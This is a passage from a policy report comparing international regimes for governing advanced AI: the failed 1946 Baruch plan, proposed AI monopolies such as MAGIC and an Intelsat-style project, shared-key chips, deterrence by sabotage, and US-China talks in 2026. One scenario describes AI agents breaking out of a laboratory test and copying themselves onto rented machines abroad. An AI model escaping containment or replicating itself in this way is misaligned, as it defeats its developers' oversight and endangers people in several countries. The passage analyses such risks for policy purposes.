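| **Opening step** | The Authority takes control of raw materials | A survey of Soviet resources, before the United States gives up anything comparable | A ban on making or using atomic weapons |
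| **American bombs** | The United States gives them up at a later stage, with no date set | Also at a later stage | Destroyed within three months of the treaty taking effect |
| **Violations** | Early warning lets other countries respond | "Immediate, swift, and sure punishment", with no Security Council veto | National courts punish offenders, and the veto remains |

The UN commission approved Baruch's plan in December 1946 by ten votes to none. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto because the plan was pointless without Soviet participation.

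### Why the plan failed

Baruch's advisers were mostly friends and associates who knew little about atomic energy, and he spent much of the negotiation trying to abolish the veto. Acheson and others objected that the veto hardly mattered. If a country broke the treaty and started making bombs, they argued, the real sanction would be the threat of war, and a Security Council veto could not prevent other countries from fighting. But Baruch had told the American public so often that abolishing it was essential that he left himself little room to compromise.

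But Stalin would probably have rejected the original plan too. It would have sent foreign geologists across Soviet territory while the United States still had the only atomic bombs and could keep making more. Acheson's committee expressly left open when American production would stop. The Soviet Union had sped up its own bomb project after Hiroshima, and a plan that required it to stop halfway would have left it relying on American good faith.

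Disagreement over the order of the steps explains the failure better than countries' reluctance to give up sovereignty, the cause given in ControlAI's *Cold War to Code War*. That reluctance was real, but American officials still proposed to surrender their own mines, plants and eventually bombs to an international body. Baruch's plan required the Soviet Union to reveal its resources before the United States disarmed, while Gromyko's required the United States to disarm before anyone had established a reliable system of control. Each government wanted the other to give up its main protection first, which was the bomb for the United States and secrecy for the Soviet Union. Commerce Secretary Henry Wallace observed at the time that American ignorance of Soviet progress was one of only two cards Moscow could play.

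Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that several causes would each have been enough. Besides the problem of sequence, they cite mutual mistrust and conflicts of interest around the world, and they conclude that better policymaking alone would not have saved the plan. By mid-1946 the American government had lost whatever hope it once had and was negotiating for propaganda purposes. The Soviet government was doing the same, while also trying to learn about the American programme.

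These explanations lead to different advice. If the order of the steps decided the outcome, negotiators should try to reach an agreement before anyone has a decisive lead to give up, as Bohr wanted. If mistrust decided it, starting earlier might have achieved little, because Los Alamos National Laboratory is right that the whole plan depended on cooperation between the two governments. One episode cannot settle the question, but it is evidence against the idea that rivals will accept a monopoly once they understand the danger, since both governments already knew what an atomic bomb could do to a city.

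### How an AI monopoly would work

An AI monopoly would need to control an essential input. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest the supply chain for advanced chips, which would take the place of uranium in the consultants' plan. The international body would hold most of these chips, employ many of the best researchers and keep its training methods secret. Outsiders could still write code and analyse data, but they could not build the most powerful systems without the body's help. Member states would share the benefits of what the body built.

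Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that this requires less intrusive monitoring than technology caps, because inspectors need not examine each training run to decide whether it is legal. An invented example shows that this depends on how many chips each country may keep. If the limit is 20,000 advanced chips and inspectors can account for them to within 5 per cent, a government could hide 1,000. At the speeds assumed earlier, those chips would need almost eight years to perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations. In the earlier example of a million chips, a government could use the same 5 per cent margin to hide enough chips to perform that many operations in 58 days.

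Even the 20,000 lawful chips could perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations in 145 days if their owner used them all for one forbidden run. The permitted number would therefore have to be very small, or inspectors would again have to check what the chips were doing. Under a monopoly, controlling who has chips replaces inspecting how they are used only if countries give up most of their advanced chips.

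Giving up AI chips would be a larger sacrifice than giving up uranium would have been in 1946, when civilian nuclear power did not exist. Hospitals, banks and search engines already use AI chips. The international body could keep the chips and rent out computing time, but it would still have to inspect what its customers did with them, and it could learn the secrets of every company and government that used its machines.

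A monopoly on the most advanced systems also does nothing about less advanced systems that are still dangerous. Emery-Xu and colleagues accept that if a modest model could help somebody make a biological weapon, the world would also need some form of global verification. Models whose weights anyone can download would be outside the monopoly from the start.

### Joint laboratories and true monopolies

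Many proposals for an international AI project would create a joint laboratory without restricting competitors. The usual model is CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva. Its member states pay according to their national income and have one vote each in its council. Its founding convention excludes military work and requires it to make its results generally available. CERN has never needed the power to stop other countries from building colliders, and it doesn't have it.

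Lewis Ho and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, propose an AI Safety Project of this kind, which would bring researchers together to study how to make AI safe. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, wants a European-led laboratory to develop trustworthy AI and make Europe more competitive (*Building CERN for AI*, 2025). Such a laboratory could produce useful safety research and give smaller countries access to equipment they cannot afford. It would not stop a military race, and if it trained leading models of its own, it would add another competitor.

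The openness that suits physics could also be dangerous in AI research. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) gives the example of a laboratory that discovers how to get the same performance from a smaller and more controllable model. If the laboratory published the method, other developers could apply it to the largest models available and make them far more capable.

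Their own proposal is a true monopoly. MAGIC would be the only organisation that could lawfully train models above a size limit, which they suggest setting at 10<sup>24</sup> operations. It would start with systems about as capable as GPT-4 and look for designs that researchers could understand and prove safe. If it succeeded, it would move on to more capable systems. Otherwise it would stop and wait for a breakthrough. A later proposal, *Taking control* (2023), combines the same consortium with a worldwide cap on compute, so that its researchers would not have to race anyone, and calls it the world's only artificial general intelligence (AGI) project. OpenAI has defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work.

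MAGIC would not bring the reduction in monitoring that Emery-Xu and colleagues expect from a monopoly, because countries would keep their data centres and each would have to make sure that the others enforced the limit. Hausenloy and colleagues think that enforcing it would need no new domestic monitoring, because cloud companies already track the size of their customers' training runs. That may be true for a start-up that rents chips, but not for an army that owns them or a cloud company whose government has told it to lie.

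Some of their precedents are also weaker than they suggest. They cite the Montreal Protocol, under which countries stopped producing the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. Manufacturers had substitutes for those chemicals, whereas nobody has yet shown how to build a highly capable AI system and prove it safe. They also cite TRIPS, the international agreement on intellectual property, as a case of sharing medicines with developing countries. But TRIPS mainly extended patent protection around the world, and developing countries had to fight for the right to make exceptions.

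*Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), from the Oxford research group Forethought, bases its proposal on the organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites. It presents Intelsat as proof that countries can jointly build a technology of great commercial and strategic importance. The United States held about 61 per cent of Intelsat when it began in 1964. Members had votes in proportion to their investment, and they promised to consult before setting up rival systems that might do Intelsat serious economic harm. The American government took on partners because it wanted a single worldwide network. The other countries accepted American control because they wanted satellites sooner than they could build their own.

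Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* applies this model to AI. The project would have a monopoly on developing AGI, in law or in practice, and its rules would make it harder for the leading country to become a dictatorship. A small group of democracies would found the project and ban frontier training outside it. Votes would be allocated by shareholding, with the United States holding 52 per cent. The United States would also run the project day to day, and other countries would have real influence over only a few decisions. This arrangement is meant to make the plan acceptable to the US government and prevent bureaucratic delays.

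The effect of the United States holding 52 per cent of the votes depends on the voting rule. Under a simple majority, the other members could never outvote it. If some decisions required two thirds of the votes, the United States would need partners with nearly 15 per cent between them to pass those decisions, but it could still veto any decision. The democratic safeguards would depend on which decisions needed the larger majority, and on whether the United States obeyed a vote it had lost.

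The Soviet Union stayed out of Intelsat and set up its own network, Intersputnik, in 1971. Having two satellite networks did no great harm, but having two AGI projects would mean a race. China would not be among the founding democracies, so it would see a project that monopolised AGI as an American-led coalition trying to dominate it. The project would be a monopoly by agreement only among its members, and for other countries it would be close to what this report calls dominance.

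Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, suggests leaving development to companies and encouraging people and governments worldwide to buy shares in them. Governments would regulate the companies and reduce the risk that any government would confiscate foreigners' shares. Bostrom describes this as basically the status quo with improvements, which makes it easier to start than a new international organisation. The model spreads the profits of AI more widely, but it does not limit how many companies race or what their home governments do with the technology in a crisis.

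| Design | Owners | Who decides | Who benefits | Are rivals barred? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic Development Authority | A UN body | A UN overseer, perhaps the Security Council | Countries, under terms fixed in the charter | Yes, from dangerous work |
| Laboratory like CERN | Member states | At CERN, each state has one vote | Anyone who can use the results | No |
| MAGIC | Signatory states | Not specified | All signatories | Yes, above 10<sup>24</sup> operations |
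| "Intelsat for AGI" | United States 52%, partners 48% | Votes follow shares | Mainly the shareholders | Yes, from frontier training |
| Open Global Investment | Shareholders worldwide | Companies, within government rules | Shareholders | No |

### Shared keys

Whoever controls the only advanced AI laboratory could become extremely powerful, so member countries would want a way to block misuse even if they were outvoted. Researchers have begun to explore whether chips could be made to block large training runs until several countries had supplied cryptographic keys. Emery-Xu and colleagues compare this to the rule that two people must act together to launch a nuclear weapon. They also think it would be easier to arrange in an international body than in national data centres, because China and the United States would be more willing to give each other a key to a third party's machines than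 to their own.

The number of keys required involves a compromise. Suppose, with invented numbers, that five countries each hold a key. Each has a 90 per cent chance of approving a worthwhile project, and a 10 per cent chance of losing its key to someone who intends to misuse the laboratory. If the countries act independently, the chance that at least *k* of *n* countries do something that each does with probability *p* is

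Σ<sub>*i*=*k*</sub><sup>*n*</sup> C(*n*, *i*) *p*<sup>*i*</sup>(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*−*i*</sup>,

where C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* countries from *n*. Setting *p* at 0.9 gives the chance that a worthwhile project goes ahead, and setting it at 0.1 gives the chance that the wrong people collect enough keys.

| Keys required out of five | Worthwhile project goes ahead | Wrong people collect enough keys |
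|---|---|---|
| 1 | Over 99.9% | 41% |
| 3 | 99.1% | 0.9% |
| 5 | 59% | 0.001% |

Three keys look like a good compromise here only if the five countries act independently. If three of them are close allies who always act together, a three-key rule gives that alliance full control. China would then insist on unanimity, and so would the United States if the positions were reversed. Unanimity would let any one member block useful work, as Russia has done with the control lists of the Wassenaar Arrangement.

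Keys also protect only what the locked machine controls. A country that controlled the building could try to alter the chips, and a thief who copied the weights of a finished model could run it elsewhere. The members could encrypt the weights and require keys to run a model as well as to train one, but the machine must decrypt the weights to run the model, and a skilled attacker might copy them while they are decrypted.

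### Vulnerable sites

A cruder safeguard is to build the laboratory where the great powers could destroy it. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that if any major power could credibly threaten a conventional strike on it, each would have an effective kill switch. Taiwan's chip production is already exposed in a similar way, though not by design.

This reverses the logic of the 1946 plan for an Atomic Development Authority, which would have spread plants among countries so that, if one seized its share, the others could start making bombs too. The vulnerable laboratory would instead let the others stop the aggressor. That approach seems better for AI, provided that the facilities are few. A country that seized a reactor would still have to make bombs, whereas a country that seized a data centre might find a finished model and start using it the same day. If the others learned of the seizure only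 after the model had given that country an advantage, having equal shares would help them little.

Leaving the laboratory vulnerable to attack has dangers too. A strike cannot recover weights that somebody has already copied. A government might destroy the laboratory because it misread an innocent project, or threaten to destroy it in an unrelated dispute. Only countries with long-range weapons could strike, so the safeguard would protect the great powers from each other, while everyone else would have to trust them. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest Singapore as a neutral location because it has good relations with both China and the United States, but it might be less willing to host a site that both countries had publicly targeted.

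### What a monopoly would cost its members

Even with good safeguards, governments would have to depend on an organisation they did not control for a technology that might decide wars. They accept similar dependence in some alliances, but an ally can rearm if the alliance breaks up. A country that had handed over its chips and its best researchers might take years to catch up with one that had secretly kept some back. The consultants of 1946 recognised this problem and required that no country be left much worse off than the others if their plan collapsed. An AI monopoly would struggle to meet that requirement, because its purpose is to stay well ahead of its members.

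Supporters can answer that the organisation would have no army. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that an international laboratory might lack the physical means to make itself a world power, just as a scientific agency with a warhead would lack a missile to put it on. The comparison is less reassuring for software that can break into computer networks or persuade people, because these uses need no separate delivery system. The more likely danger is that one state, or a group of states, takes control of the organisation and shuts the others out.

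A monopoly would also put all the world's advanced research in one place. Hausenloy and colleagues concede that several groups trying different approaches would probably make faster progress on safety, and suggest that a network of fewer than ten laboratories might be a reasonable compromise. Each extra laboratory is another place secrets could leak from. But if there were only one laboratory and one of its systems escaped, nobody outside would have a comparable system to use against it.

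Secrecy would be hard to maintain in either case. Hausenloy and colleagues propose background checks, machines with no internet connection and prison sentences for leaks. They cite the Manhattan Project as proof that a secret can be kept, since about 130,000 people worked on it without the public finding out. But Soviet agents inside the project, including the physicist Klaus Fuchs, passed on details of the bomb's design. A consortium that recruited from rival countries would find it harder to check loyalty than the Manhattan Project did.

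Poorer countries would have the least influence over these arrangements. MAGIC would let any country join and share in its discoveries, which is more than poorer countries can expect from a race between companies. But security would limit who could work on the most advanced research, so most members would have to trust the laboratory's account of its findings. Countries outside the Intelsat-style project would depend on whatever inducements its members chose to offer. A promise to share benefits is more credible when the recipient could do some harm by leaving, and a country without chips or researchers could do little.

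### Whether one leader would win anyway

Some of these objections would be weaker if one state or company were going to dominate the technology anyway. The United States had a temporary monopoly on nuclear weapons after 1945. The consultants of 1946 expected the American position to change profoundly within five to twenty years. The first Soviet test came in August 1949, little more than three years later, and surprised most American intelligence and military planners. The United States did not use its monopoly to prevent the Soviet Union from building a bomb, partly out of restraint and partly because it had fewer than 20 bombs in 1947, which made the monopoly much less useful for coercing a large country than it sounded. Emery-Xu and colleagues warn that the first owner of a transformative AI system may not show the same restraint. It may not face the same shortage either, since a finished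 model can run in many copies at once.

Whether a lead compounds depends on how quickly AI improves. Suppose two developers follow the same path, three months apart. If capability doubles every *d* months, the leader's capability is 2<sup>3/*d*</sup> times the follower's.

| Time for capability to double | Leader's advantage from a three-month lead |
|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.2 times |
| 6 months | 1.4 times |
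| 3 months | 2 times |
| 1 month | 8 times |

A constant three-month lead becomes far more valuable as progress accelerates. If AI systems start doing most AI research, a lead that once meant slightly better products could give the leader several times the research capacity of its closest rival. This calculation leaves out the possibility that the follower may copy the leader's discoveries and shorten the gap, or that the leader may use its extra capacity to attack the follower and make the gap permanent.

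Rising costs favour the largest developers. Ben Cottier, Robi Rahman and colleagues estimated in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (2024) that the cost of the most expensive training runs had grown 2.4 times a year since 2016 and would pass a billion dollars by 2027. At that rate, the most expensive run would cost 100 billion dollars by the early 2030s. Few companies could pay that, but the United States and China both could, so on this evidence high costs are more likely to reduce the number of companies in the race than to leave only one country in it. The trend may also end well before then if investors stop expecting a return.

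The lead has changed hands often. On Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare the answers of two anonymous models, Anthropic took first place from OpenAI in March 2024. Within a year, OpenAI, Google and xAI had each held first place as well. These changes happened while costs were rising, so scale alone did not protect the leader.

This is weaker evidence against dominance than it appears. The site measures which answers people like, which may have little to do with finding military targets or speeding up research. It also ranks only models that developers have released, and a company could keep a better one for its own use. All four companies were American, so the rankings show how closely firms can follow each other when they hire from the same pool of researchers and buy the same chips, not how closely a Chinese developer could follow if it had trouble buying those chips. Most importantly,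 the record comes from a period when people still did most of the research. In *Thoughts on AGI and world government*, MacAskill and Hadshar (2026) say that competitors could soon catch up with the first AGI and existing governments could cope, but they also list much more disruptive outcomes.

Emery-Xu and colleagues see some advantages in a natural monopoly. A leader far enough ahead would have no reason to neglect safety, and its rivals might stop racing because they could not win. Governments could use chip controls and shared research to create such a monopoly deliberately. If the United States and the European Union pooled their resources, other great powers might find it hopeless to compete. This reasoning depends on a country accepting defeat when it is about to lose. It might instead take greater risks in a last attempt to catch up, or attack while it still could.

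### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, who also argue for non-proliferation in *Superintelligence Strategy*, think the threat of attack could prevent dominance without a treaty. They call the idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction. In their view, no great power could safely let a rival build an AI system far more capable than people, because the rival could use it to dominate everyone else or lose control of it and endanger everyone. Other powers would therefore sabotage the project, and a government that expected this would not attempt it.

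A state might begin the sabotage covertly, by spying on a rival's project and then using cyberattacks to corrupt its training runs or damage its power supply. If these failed, it could bomb the data centre. Hendrycks and his co-authors believe this already describes the present situation, because large AI projects are so vulnerable. To make the situation more stable, they propose that states explain in advance what would provoke each kind of attack and build data centres away from cities, so that a strike would kill fewer people.

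Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND question the comparison with nuclear deterrence in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025). Under mutual assured destruction, a government retaliates after an attack it can hardly fail to notice, whereas under MAIM it has to attack first, based on a guess about what a rival's computers will soon be able to do. Jason Ross Arnold develops this point in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025). A government might start a war for nothing if it overestimates its rival's progress, and would strike too late if it underestimates it.

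Sabotage may also do less than its planners hope. Suppose a country divides a training run equally among four data centres, and an enemy destroys one. The other three can resume from the last saved copy of the model, and the rest of the work would take a third longer. To stop the project, the enemy would have to hit all four, then keep hitting whatever replaced them. Each attack would make the victim more likely to hide its data centres or put them underground.

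Governments have also hesitated to attack much weaker opponents than today's great powers. The Kennedy and Johnson administrations considered attacking China's nuclear facilities before its first test in 1964, but decided against it. Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear facilities in 2025, but Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. No country has bombed a nuclear-armed great power to stop it from acquiring a new technology. Cyberattacks are a more believable threat because they are easier to deny and less likely to start a war, but the victim can usually repair the damage.

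Defenders of MAIM could fairly reply that deterrence does not need certainty, because a government planning to build a vastly superior AI system would have to consider that a frightened rival might attack, even if the attack seemed irrational. This gives both sides a reason to avoid surprises, but deterrence works only while each can see and reach the other's main data centres. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty banned deliberate concealment from the other side's satellites, and Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest similar language to keep large data centres visible and vulnerable. Two rivals who would never share a laboratory might agree to such a ban if each accepted that its most valuable data centres would remain easy to destroy.

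## The regimes compared on the same cases

The comparison below shows how each regime would handle the same problems if it worked roughly as its designers intended. The club consists of the United States and China. Verified limits mean a worldwide ceiling on training compute. The monopoly is a single international laboratory with almost all the advanced chips, and the dominant power is one country.

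### An accident inside a leading developer

Suppose AI agents break out of a test at a leading laboratory, as OpenAI's did in July 2026, but this time copy themselves onto rented machines in several countries.

Under non-proliferation, officials watch what crosses the club's borders, but this accident happens inside the club. The developer would probably notice first and its own government next. Other members might learn of it only when the agents reached their networks, and those members could not order the developer to stop. They might also mistake the accident for an attack. A Chinese ministry whose computers were attacked by an American AI system would have good reason to suspect the US government, so a promise between members to warn each other quickly would be very useful.

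Inspectors who measure compute would do no better once the accident had begun, because a training run that goes wrong uses the same chips and electricity as one that goes right. A ceiling on compute reduces the risk beforehand by preventing developers from building the largest systems, but only to the extent that larger systems are more dangerous. If the regime also required permits, auditors could examine a model in advance and suspend similar work elsewhere after an accident.

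The managers of an international monopoly could halt all the world's frontier work the same afternoon, without worrying that a competitor would use the pause to overtake them. But they would have assured every member government that their laboratory was safe, which would give them a motive to keep quiet about a near miss, so outside inspectors would need the right to enter the laboratory and talk to its staff.

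### A small group with a copied model

In this case a dozen people get hold of a model that can guide them through making a pathogen. They remove its safeguards and run it on a few rented chips.

Counting chips would not find a group using a copied model, since the group could stay below even the limit of 16 H100s in MIRI's draft treaty. Under any of the regimes, police, intelligence agencies, cloud companies and firms that sell synthetic DNA would have to catch it. The regimes differ mainly in how likely the group is to get a copy. Non-proliferation helps if members guard their weights and stop publishing dangerous models. A compute ceiling does not protect weights from theft, and a model trained lawfully below the ceiling may still be dangerous. A monopoly leaves only one place to steal a model from, but it cannot recall models that people downloaded before it began.

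The great powers' interests are closest here. The South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026) reports that both governments worry about terrorists and criminal gangs misusing AI. But they disagree about who is stealing it. According to Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026), a memo by Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to take frontier AI from American companies. Members of a club who suspect each other of theft will find it hard to share details of how they protect their model weights.

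### A covert programme by a middle power

An industrial country outside the club that tried to assemble 10,000 advanced chips in secret would probably use the same routes as Chinese companies. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had forecast that by the end of 2027 China would get nearly a third of its advanced compute by renting data centres abroad and another 7 per cent by smuggling, according to *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* in The Straits Times. The American government tightened its rules on both routes in November, but the forecast suggests how much compute can get past a regime that relies on export controls alone.

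At the speeds assumed earlier, 10,000 chips perform 10<sup>25</sup> operations in 29 days. How much the violator would gain depends on how much compute everyone else is using. Under non-proliferation, the violator would still be far behind the club's members. Under a worldwide ceiling of 10<sup>24</sup> operations, the same run would produce a model trained with ten times the compute anyone else may lawfully use. So although a low ceiling gives inspectors more time, it also makes a small violation more rewarding.

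A monopoly does best in this case, at least in theory. The international laboratory would still be ahead of the violator, and a group of 10,000 chips would be conspicuous if hardly anyone were allowed to own them.

In every case, powerful states would have to punish the violator once the violation was discovered. A middle power with a patron on the Security Council could expect the kind of protection that Russia and China gave Iran in 2026. Verified limits have a modest diplomatic advantage here, because leading states that accept restraint themselves can more credibly demand it from others.

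### A race between the United States and China

Non-proliferation permits this race, because both countries are in the club and each may train whatever it likes. They could agree on how to use the results, and a small club would at least leave them with fewer other competitors.

Verified limits address the race directly. Satellites and inspectors would probably notice a large new training project, and the other side could respond by resuming its own training. That threat works well when both sides have similar numbers of chips. But suppose the United States has a million declared chips and China has 200,000, and the agreement collapses. A training run of 10<sup>27</sup> operations would take the United States 29 days and China 145, so China would finish nearly four months later. China would therefore have reason to insist that any ceiling also narrow the gap in chips, which the United States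 would have reason to refuse.

An international monopoly would end the race between the two countries if both handed over their chips. If only one did, the international laboratory would take that country's place in the race. Dominance ends the race only when one side wins, and the period just before that is dangerous.

### Capture by the strongest member

Other countries would usually notice if the strongest member were bending a regime to its own purposes, but they would find it much harder to do anything about it.

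In a non-proliferation regime, the strongest supplier can exempt its friends from the rules and change the terms for its customers. KJZZ reports that Trump said on 20 November that he would not let American companies build data centres outside the United States, and announced penalties for those that tried. If he carries this out, the companies' foreign customers will depend on data centres in the United States, even in countries that have just promised to help Washington protect its supply chain. They could object, look for another supplier or try to build their own, any of which would weaken the regime.

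A powerful state could capture verified limits more quietly. It might press for a ceiling just above its own best model, place spies among the inspectors, or leave when the agreement no longer suited it. Other states would still have their chips and could resume training, so they would lose less than under non-proliferation or an international monopoly.

If one country took control of the laboratory, the others would lose most under a monopoly, because they would have given up the means to compete. Shared keys and a site vulnerable to missile attack might deter a sudden seizure. They are less useful against a country that gradually fills the senior posts with its own people and pays so much of the budget that nobody dares to offend it, because no single step would justify a missile strike.

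| Case | Non-proliferation | Verified limits | International monopoly | Dominance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Accident at a leading developer** | Other members may learn late and cannot stop the work | A ceiling rules out the largest systems, but compute checks miss accidents below it | Managers can halt everything at once, but may conceal the accident | The leader can afford caution, but nobody can require it |
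| **Small group with a copied model** | Helps if members guard weights and stop publishing them | Chip counts miss the group | Leaves one place to guard, but older models stay in circulation | Similar to a monopoly, if the leader keeps its weights secret |
| **Covert programme by a middle power** | Spies and suppliers may notice. A patron can block punishment, but the violator still trails the club | Inspectors have wider access, but a successful violator may overtake everyone | Hidden chips stand out and the laboratory stays ahead. Members must still enforce the ban | The leader can act alone, with nobody to check its evidence |
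| **US-China race** | Permits it | Restrains it if chip stocks are similar | Ends it only if both join | Ends it after one side wins |
| **Capture by the strongest member** | Others can protest or seek new suppliers | Others keep their chips and can resume training | Others have little left to resist with | Already complete |

### Which facts favour which regime

Non-proliferation is weakest against the race, verified limits against the small group, and monopoly against capture. The choice between them therefore depends on which dangers are largest, and a rough calculation can show how four facts about the technology affect that choice.

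Let *n* be the number of developers in the club and *r* the chance that any one of them causes a catastrophe in a given year. As long as these chances are small, the yearly risk under non-proliferation is about *nr*. A ceiling on compute lowers each developer's risk to *s*, but adds a risk *v* that somebody breaks the ceiling and causes a catastrophe before anyone can respond. A monopoly leaves one developer with risk *r*, but adds a risk *c* that someone captures it, which counts here as a catastrophe too. The yearly risks are then:

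- non-proliferation: *nr*
- verified limits: *ns* + *v*
- international monopoly: *r* + *c*

Verified limits are safer than non-proliferation when *v* < *n*(*r* − *s*), and a monopoly is safer than non-proliferation when *c* < (*n* − 1)*r*. With invented values of three developers (*n* = 3), *r* at 1 per cent and *s* at 0.2 per cent, verified limits are safer if *v* is below 2.4 per cent a year, and a monopoly is safer if *c* is below 2 per cent.

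The choice of regime depends partly on whether risks level off. If developers learn to build safe systems and both *r* and *s* fall tenfold, the permitted values of *v* and *c* fall to 0.24 and 0.2 per cent. Few inspectorates or international laboratories could guarantee values that low, so non-proliferation would be the safer choice. If *r* stays high, the more demanding regimes are worth their own risks.

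If governments can find and stop a violation before breakout, *v* is small and verified limits look good. Otherwise, *v* could easily exceed 2.4 per cent. Hidden rivals would also threaten a monopoly, but less so while its own systems remained ahead of theirs.

Whether *n* stays small depends on whether outsiders can have the benefits without the dangerous inputs. Access over the internet satisfies many users, but if ordinary economies need large numbers of advanced chips on their own soil, both a club and a monopoly will have trouble withholding them. Letting countries keep the chips and checking how they use them would then be more practical.

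Rising costs or a widening lead could concentrate capability and reduce *n* without any treaty. This would make an international monopoly easier to create, but the monopoly would prevent fewer accidents, because (*n* − 1)*r* approaches zero as *n* approaches one. Its remaining advantage over dominance would be that other countries have some say in what the leader does.

The evidence on AI in late 2026 does not clearly favour one regime. Most civilian users do not need to own model weights, though many still want their own chips. Accidents at leading developers give little sign that the risk has levelled off. Governments might catch a modest hidden project in time, but not a great power that openly turned its declared chips to forbidden training. Open-weight models are only months behind the leaders, which is evidence against concentration so far. A club alone looks inadequate, but nobody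 has shown that *v* or *c* would be low enough to make either alternative safer.

### How the regimes help and obstruct one another

Governments can combine these regimes. Denying countries advanced chips can make limits easier to verify later, because inspectors can check a country more lightly if it has no large stock of them.

Denial can also make limits harder to reach if they require the excluded country's consent. Bessent said in November that China was ordering few H200s "as they try to build out their own chip stack", according to The Straits Times. A separate Chinese supply chain would make later inspections harder, because inspectors can hardly track chips from factories they have never entered. Even if Chinese chips remain inferior, denial widens the gap in computing power that a later agreement would have to bridge.

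The excluded country may also control something the club needs. China produces 99 per cent of the world's primary low-purity gallium, a metal used in some chips. It banned exports of gallium and other minerals to the United States in December 2024 to retaliate for American chip controls, and suspended the ban a year later as part of a trade truce. After Washington tightened its controls again in November 2026, China's commerce ministry accused it of violating the two leaders' understandings but extended the suspension. Zhao Minghao of Fudan University told The Straits Times that Beijing retained a "re-escalation switch" in case the next American measure went further.

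Caps can tempt closely matched rivals to cheat, and Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that they could also prevent a monopoly from ever emerging. But near-equality also makes retaliation credible, as in the example of a million chips against 200,000. Whether near-equality encourages or discourages cheating depends on how quickly the parties would discover a violation. It should discourage cheating if they would know within days, but if detection would take a year, several countries could each take the lead with a single secret project.

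A monopoly depends on the other two regimes more than its supporters usually admit. It has to deny outsiders the chips, as a non-proliferation regime does, and verify that nobody has hidden any, as a regime of verified limits does. It could also make limits on development much easier to apply, since most of the dangerous work would be in one place. A government whose eventual goal was a monopoly would therefore lose little by starting with a register of chips and better protection for model weights. It would lose more by starting with a coalition against China, because the coalition's members would get used to their advantage and China would have spent years learning to do without them.

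### What the United States and China have agreed

Almost none of this is under negotiation. On 20 September 2026 Bessent proposed an AI alert system to Chinese officials in Manhattan, but the talks left out chip export controls, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*. The trade board that the two governments had agreed on earlier in the year seems to leave AI, advanced chips and export controls "outside the room", according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*. These omissions matter more than the friendly tone of the talks because each of the three regimes would need an understanding about chips.

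On 25 September, after Xi's state visit, the White House announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, and a channel for reporting incidents. The two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). They did not publish a definition of an incident, so a government could easily decide that an embarrassing accident at one of its own laboratories did not qualify. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, points out that it is also unclear what each side would have to tell the other.

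Bessent gave a fuller account on 10 November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two sides to exchange their best methods of testing advanced models before release, and that he warned against "illusions" about their differences. The alert channel was still not operational a few days later. VOA, citing Reuters, reported that communication relied largely on direct contact between senior officials. That may work when Bessent can reach his Chinese counterpart, Vice Premier He Lifeng, but it is a poor substitute for staff on both sides who are on duty at night and know what to ask.

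The tone was warmer at the Shenzhen summit on 19 November. In its account of the meeting, China promised greater cooperation on AI and an action plan for "strategic stability", but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported no major breakthrough. Neither leader announced that the channel had opened. According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, the two governments have not explained how anyone would monitor their oral understanding on human control of military AI.

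### Resistance to slowing down

American officials have openly opposed global governance of AI. Kratsios wrote that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance" and rejected any "globalist scheme of control". Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, reports that the United States has asked the G20, the group of large economies, not to govern AI. This opposition rules out an international monopoly for now, and probably an inspectorate with power to refuse training runs.

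Trump has left more room for milder rules. After Shenzhen he said that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but "not if it's going to destroy trillions of dollars of value" (Frudd, 2026, *Bessent*). A ceiling low enough to slow the leading companies would surely fail that test. Trump also said that "whoever wins SI wins", which is close to the case for dominance. On 30 September, five days after the White House announced the dialogue, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth set out plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the armed forces' use of AI and drones.

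China uses more cooperative language, but it has not offered to slow down either. It is building its own chips and opposes American limits on its access to foreign ones. Xi's call for AI to stay under human control is compatible with developing it as fast as possible.

Political opinion may change faster than official policy. The Republicans lost the midterm elections in November. Late that month Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on artificial superintelligence, VOA reports. One legislator's appeal is far from a negotiating position, and a pause that bound only American companies would not be an arms control agreement. Still, her appeal shows that there is no settled American consensus behind the administration's opposition to any limit on development.

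The two governments have so far accepted something like the norms-of-use part of NPT+, but not a common policy of denial. Verified limits would require each to open its data centres to the other, and neither has suggested doing so. Their trade truce is an encouraging precedent because it shows that they can keep up mutual restraint despite serious provocation. But under the truce, each can see whether the other is shipping minerals or charging tariffs, and can reverse its own concessions within days. An AI agreement would have to offer similar assurance about work done inside buildings.

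### Countries outside the likely club

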